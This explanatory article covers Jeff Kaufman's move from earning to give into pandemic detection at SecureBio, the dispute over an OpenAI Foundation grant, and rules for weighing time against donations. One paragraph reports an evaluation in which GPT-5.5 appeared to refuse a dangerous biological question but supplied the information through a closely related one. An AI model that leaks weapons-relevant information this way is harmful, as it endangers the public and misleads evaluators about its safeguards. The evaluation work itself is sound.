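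The grant is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. The group's record in March 2026 was seven days, for a measles detection. Most of the reduction should come from better transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing. Kaufman expects to reach three days by mid-2027, which he considers close to the limit of current technology. Shipping takes about three-quarters of a day, preparation half a day, the sequencing run a full day, and analysis a few hours. SecureBio also plans to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week and to collect swabs in three more cities.

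Kaufman gave a rule for comparing speed with sensitivity. A system that is twice as sensitive detects an outbreak one doubling earlier, so it can be slower by one doubling time and perform about as well. Saving eleven days is therefore worth a fourfold gain in sensitivity if infections double every five and a half days, a twofold gain if they double every eleven, and only about a 30% gain if they double once a month. The grant's emphasis on speed thus helps most against fast outbreaks, and less against one that spreads as slowly as HIV. Once the cheap improvements are gone, however, doubling sensitivity roughly doubles the cost of the system.

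The source of the money caused a dispute. SecureBio's AI division assesses whether models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon, and the division might go easier on OpenAI if Detection hoped for another grant. The foundation and the company also have almost identical boards. When Kaufman first told his team that someone at OpenAI wanted to discuss preparing for AI-assisted pandemics, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making models that could help cause one.

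Kaufman raised the problem himself when he announced the grant. SecureBio's two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, the grant can fund only Detection, and its terms do not restrict what anyone at SecureBio can publish. His main evidence was an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when the foundation was still considering the application. The AI division reported that on several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the information by answering a closely related one. This is good evidence that the division did not hold back when it had a clear reason to, but it is only one case. Kaufman also expected any problem to be a slow drift towards generosity, which would be harder to spot. He asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive, and said he would object publicly, and resign if necessary, if anyone used Detection's funding to pressure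 the evaluators.

One commenter was not persuaded, and thought that the grant would give OpenAI licence to keep developing dangerous biological capabilities and that a resignation would achieve little because someone with fewer scruples would take over. The commenter argued that a foundation that respected SecureBio's independence would have given it several years of funding at once. More broadly, the commenter objected that Kaufman was reasoning as AI companies had when they justified each step by saying that their own contribution made little difference or did some good. The commenter said those steps had together produced the race that SecureBio was trying to protect people from.

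Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless but did not see how refusing the money would slow it down. He called the grant a rounding error compared with the commercial pressures on the company. SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, which he conceded might have been a mistake. He saw a larger threat to honest evaluation in AI companies deciding who may test their models and on what terms, and he wanted governments to require access. Companies also usually pay for their own evaluations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, and no division between teams protects the evaluators from that incentive. His biggest concern about the grant was that OpenAI might use it as political cover to avoid costlier steps that would reduce the risk more.

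His reply answers the claim that this one grant would make OpenAI less careful well, but it is weaker on the broader objection. A grant too small to change a company's behaviour can still help make it normal for safety groups to depend on the industry, and SecureBio already depends on it heavily. Kaufman estimated that refusing only money connected to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. If SecureBio had also refused money from Anthropic's employees and from Coefficient Giving, he thought it would probably have had to shrink drastically or do less valuable work to satisfy other funders.

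## How the case is used in arguments about when to switch

Kaufman now serves as an example both of earning to give and of leaving it. *Earning to give*, a guide by the charity 80,000 Hours, uses him as its main illustration and then reports that he left that path. The guide compares an engineer in his position with the head of a charity.

| | Google software engineer | Non-profit chief executive |
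|---|---|---|
| Salary | $250,000 | $65,000 |
| Donations | $125,000 | $0 |
| Left to live on, before tax | $125,000 | $65,000 |
| Direct effect of the work | Neutral | Very positive |

80,000 Hours introduces the table by saying that Kaufman earned enough to pay several chief executives, though the donations it lists would cover slightly less than two. It warns that the figures do not prove he did more good at Google than he would have at a charity, because there may have been no good chief executives in his areas who needed the money. The table also compares him with somebody else, but to decide whether to leave Google he had to compare his donations with what he himself would add at a particular organisation, which the table does not show.

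80,000 Hours concludes that earning to give is not usually the best way to make an impact, but that many people should consider it. It suggests that readers use the path as a baseline by estimating how much they could donate from the best-paid harmless job they would do well in, and then look for something better. Earning to give is most attractive to people who already have a well-paid job they like, or who know of no good alternative. Kaufman's departure is consistent with this advice, since he left when he found work he thought was better than the baseline.

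The guide quotes Kaufman's estimate, from a December 2022 radio interview, that about $1 million donated to GiveWell's recommended charities had saved something like 200 lives at $5,000 each. It gives no comparable figure for his later work at the NAO.

The June 2026 profile *Jeff Kaufman* presents his career as a progression. In the interview, he calls the donations very useful but says he thought he could be more useful by applying his skills directly. Giving What We Can, where Kaufman is a director of the US arm, describes the same two steps in its biography, also called *Jeff Kaufman*. Neither account mentions his move to Wave, which failed, so readers learn only of the move that worked.

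Several readers have asked Kaufman how to follow him into pandemic detection. In 2023, a new computer science graduate asked whether it was possible to learn the biology on the job. He answered that this would be easier for beginners if the field had more senior people looking to mentor someone. In April 2025, an engineer with four years in mobile development asked how to enter the field. Kaufman recommended side projects to find out whether you like the work and show people what you can do. But the NAO was not hiring, and he apologised for having no good advice on getting in.

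### Time or donations?

In October 2023 Kaufman suggested that people who were earning to give should apply for a direct role and ask the organisation whether it would rather have their time or their donations. 80,000 Hours recommends a similar question. For example, someone who could donate $30,000 a year might ask a charity whether it would prefer the money or a new member of staff who donated nothing. 80,000 Hours adds that people can't always ask so explicitly, and that those early in their careers will struggle to judge how good they could become at direct work. One advantage of Kaufman's version is that the organisation has assessed the applicant before it answers.

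The rule behind the question is to switch if

W − H > D,

where W is the value of your work in a year, H is the value of the work that the next-best hire would have done, and D is the donations you would stop making. All three are in dollars of donations. The salary drops out if the organisation would pay either person about the same. If it would otherwise leave the job empty, H is zero, but your salary becomes an extra cost.

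For Kaufman, D was about $326,000, the fall in the household's giving between 2021 and 2023. Two earlier estimates can be used for W. Todd's range for supporting roles starts at $400,000, and Kaufman guessed $3 million for a typical person working in a priority area. The table shows the annual gain or loss from switching, W − H − D.

| Next-best hire | W = $400,000 | W = $3 million |
|---|---|---|
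| Would add nothing | +$74,000 | +$2,674,000 |
| Half as good | −$126,000 | +$1,174,000 |
| 90% as good | −$286,000 | −$26,000 |

Todd tried to allow for the next-best hire in his figures. If he succeeded, the first row is the right one for his $400,000. Even in that row, the gain is 36 times larger under the higher estimate than under the lower one. If the estimates do not already allow for the next-best hire, a replacement who is half as good turns the smaller gain into a loss, and one who is 90% as good makes the move a slight loss even at $3 million. Using the longer-run average of $178,000 for D would turn two of the three losses into gains.

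Kaufman's experience makes a figure well above $400,000 plausible for him. But deciding by this rule requires a good estimate of W − H, and the reason to ask the organisation is that it should know more about this than the applicant does.

An organisation's answer about whether it would prefer an applicant or a donation may still mislead, since employers who want to recruit have a reason to exaggerate. The question is also hypothetical, so an organisation can say it would prefer a worker to $300,000 without having to turn down the money. And the question compares the applicant's time with money given to that organisation, whereas most donors give elsewhere. Even if the NAO had said it would rather have Kaufman than $326,000, this would not have shown that his work would do more good than the couple's gifts to GiveWell and the EA movement.

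Organisations may not know much about the next-best hire either. Several people with experience of hiring discussed this in the comments on Rowe's *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023). The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism could not remember a case in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might be twice as valuable as the second. Sometimes the gap was so large that the centre hired nobody. But a manager who mostly filled operations jobs had found a second candidate who seemed worth hiring in about 15 of the last 20 or so searches, and the final choice was often fairly arbitrary. A third commenter, who wanted the movement to pay lower salaries, expected the second choice to be only about 10% worse on average.

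These guesses correspond to the last two rows of the table, so the disagreement is large enough to reverse the answer. More hiring experience may not resolve it. The operations manager pointed out that interviews and work tests predict later performance only moderately well, and that an organisation never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

### How the answer changed with the money

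Donations became more valuable soon after Kaufman left Google, when FTX collapsed in November 2022. An organisation that would have chosen another worker over another donor that June might well have chosen the donor by the end of the year. When Kaufman reviewed his move in October 2023, the main thing he would not have predicted was the funding environment, in which earning to give had become more valuable again and organisations found it harder to stay funded. He still thought his work was worth enough more than his donations to justify the move, but warned that this "won't be the case for everyone". He followed this directly with his advice to ask about time or donations.

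Rowe, who had founded a small animal welfare charity, gave another reason to value donors, specifically those who give roughly $1,000 to $25,000 a year. A charity that needs $1 million and gets $850,000 of it from one funder may have to close if that funder changes its mind, but a charity with 100 donors giving $10,000 each can lose several of them and carry on. Rowe also thought that more donors would spread power within the movement, and that 5,000 more people giving $20,000 a year would raise $100 million. On this view, a dollar from an independent donor is worth more than another dollar from the largest funder, so D in the rule is higher.

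One commenter, who worked in AI safety, objected that mid-sized donors may hesitate to support an organisation that Open Philanthropy has turned down, because they assume Open Philanthropy's staff know more than they do. If they all defer, a charity with many donors still depends on Open Philanthropy's judgement. Others replied that Open Philanthropy lacked the time to evaluate everything and so missed good projects.

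In the same discussion, a commenter cited the giving of Kaufman's household as a kind of commitment that had become rarer. Kaufman replied that he was now earning about a third of what he could make in industry, but that he and Wise had always kept a relatively large amount in absolute terms. He expected that most people who had spent those years in direct work had lived on less and saved less. Rowe's argument is partly compatible with direct work. Even in 2023, Kaufman's household gave about three times the top of Rowe's range, and Rowe himself thought that many employees of EA organisations could give as mid-sized donors.

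By the end of 2025, Kaufman expected money to become plentiful again. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he noted that many employees of the AI company Anthropic sympathised with EA and might soon have a great deal to give. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people one year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all in the first year or split it evenly between the two. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding in the first year but only 1% in the next, so giving it in the first year would probably do more good.

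His experience running the NAO supported this, because he had found that programmes take time to expand. He thought the work he most wanted to support might soon be short of capacity rather than money, and that donations were especially useful if they helped organisations prepare. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. But he warned that Anthropic could fail, or that its staff might have to wait years to sell shares or might want to fund other things.

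Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, built on Kaufman's post about when to donate to argue that people should also change jobs. He thought it was a great time to move into direct work, particularly to found organisations that could later use a lot of money well. People who started now would have experience by the time the new money created jobs that needed it. He expected earning to give to lose relative value, and suggested that if a field's funding doubled, the next donation might do only half as much good. For Kaufman, that would cut D from $326,000 to $163,000. If his work was worth $400,000 and the next-best hire was half as good, switching would go from a loss of $126,000 to a gain of $37,000.

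In the short run, though, Kaufman's argument can also support staying in a well-paid job. If a donation this year is worth much more than one next year, a high earner could work one more year and give away as much as possible. But people take time to become useful. Kaufman learned almost everything he knows about his field on the job, and anyone who waits for the money to arrive will start learning later.

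Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, encouraged people to move to direct work. He wrote in May that his own switch had been "well worth it" despite the much smaller donations. He saw many projects that mainly needed dedicated people to start them, and said he would be excited for others to switch.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used a year earlier. Pollard valued the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stakes at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the company also planned to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and that it said about half of its employees took part in its donation-matching scheme.

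Much of this money has yet to reach charities. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The head of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that grew partly out of Rowe's, expected substantial new support for animal advocacy but still saw an outsize role for midsize donors. The listing strengthens the forecast that money will be plentiful, but it doesn't yet show that ordinary donations have lost their value. A public share price is a firmer basis for a career decision than a private valuation, but people who switch because of the listing are still relying heavily on the price of one company's shares, much as some of the optimism in early 2022 relied on FTX.

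### Who else could make the move?

Even if a field is short of people, a given engineer may not be one of those it needs. Kaufman had advantages that most readers of his posts lack. He was well known long before he changed jobs. The student who introduced him at Swarthmore College in 2017 mentioned his coverage in the press and in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, which presented him as a leading example of earning to give. He also had senior experience, three strong options and substantial savings. In 2026 he calculated that the couple would have about $1 million left after paying off their mortgage.

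Kaufman's experience made his work more valuable and made a comparable next-best hire harder to find. His reputation helped organisations see this before they employed him. His savings didn't make his work more valuable, but they could have supported him if the move had failed. Someone without savings could agree with everything he has written about funding and still be right to stay in their current job. They can use his test to avoid the worst outcome, because they can apply and ask before resigning.

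His story may also make switching look easier than it is, because people who try and fail rarely publish an account of it. Kaufman is an exception, since he wrote about losing his job at Wave. Without a record of the other failures, readers can't use his success in 2022 to estimate their own chances.

Evidence on hiring gives a better idea of the odds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents. Many of the field's research fellowships, the usual way in, accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise them. Jobs in operations and in building up the field often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The evidence for this last point is anecdotal, and according to the review, much of the published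 information is old or unreliable. If the pattern is right, organisations badly need people with Kaufman's combination of management experience and long involvement in the movement, but will turn away most of the people inspired by him.

Experience alone is often not enough to switch fields. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from summer 2026, reports many stories of mid-career people who wanted to work in AI safety but struggled to get in. Fellowships suit people just starting out, but an established professional would have to give up a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no guarantee of work afterwards. The post proposes inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, funding those who want to switch, and matching them with advisers or co-founders. One commenter doubted that the field should remove all the obstacles,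 since they may select for commitment, but acknowledged that family responsibilities can stop committed people too.

Some organisations have good candidates but too little money to hire them. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal for $3.9 million by a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a strong pool of applicants and warns that funding might limit how many it can hire. An organisation asking for donations has a reason to stress this, but Kaufman (2025), in *Software Engineering at SecureBio*, described a similar problem on his own team. He recalled telling software engineers who seemed really great that he wished he could hire them, but that it depended on funding and some questions of strategy. To the extent that money was the obstacle, he might well have preferred an engineer's donations to their time.

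That changed in October 2025, when SecureBio advertised two software jobs that required no background in biology. The engineer who had asked Kaufman for advice that April could have applied. Kaufman's team was hiring engineers again the following June, before SecureBio announced the OpenAI Foundation's grant. In *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers*, Kaufman (2026) explained that the team had to cut its processing time from about twelve hours to two while more than doubling the amount of data.
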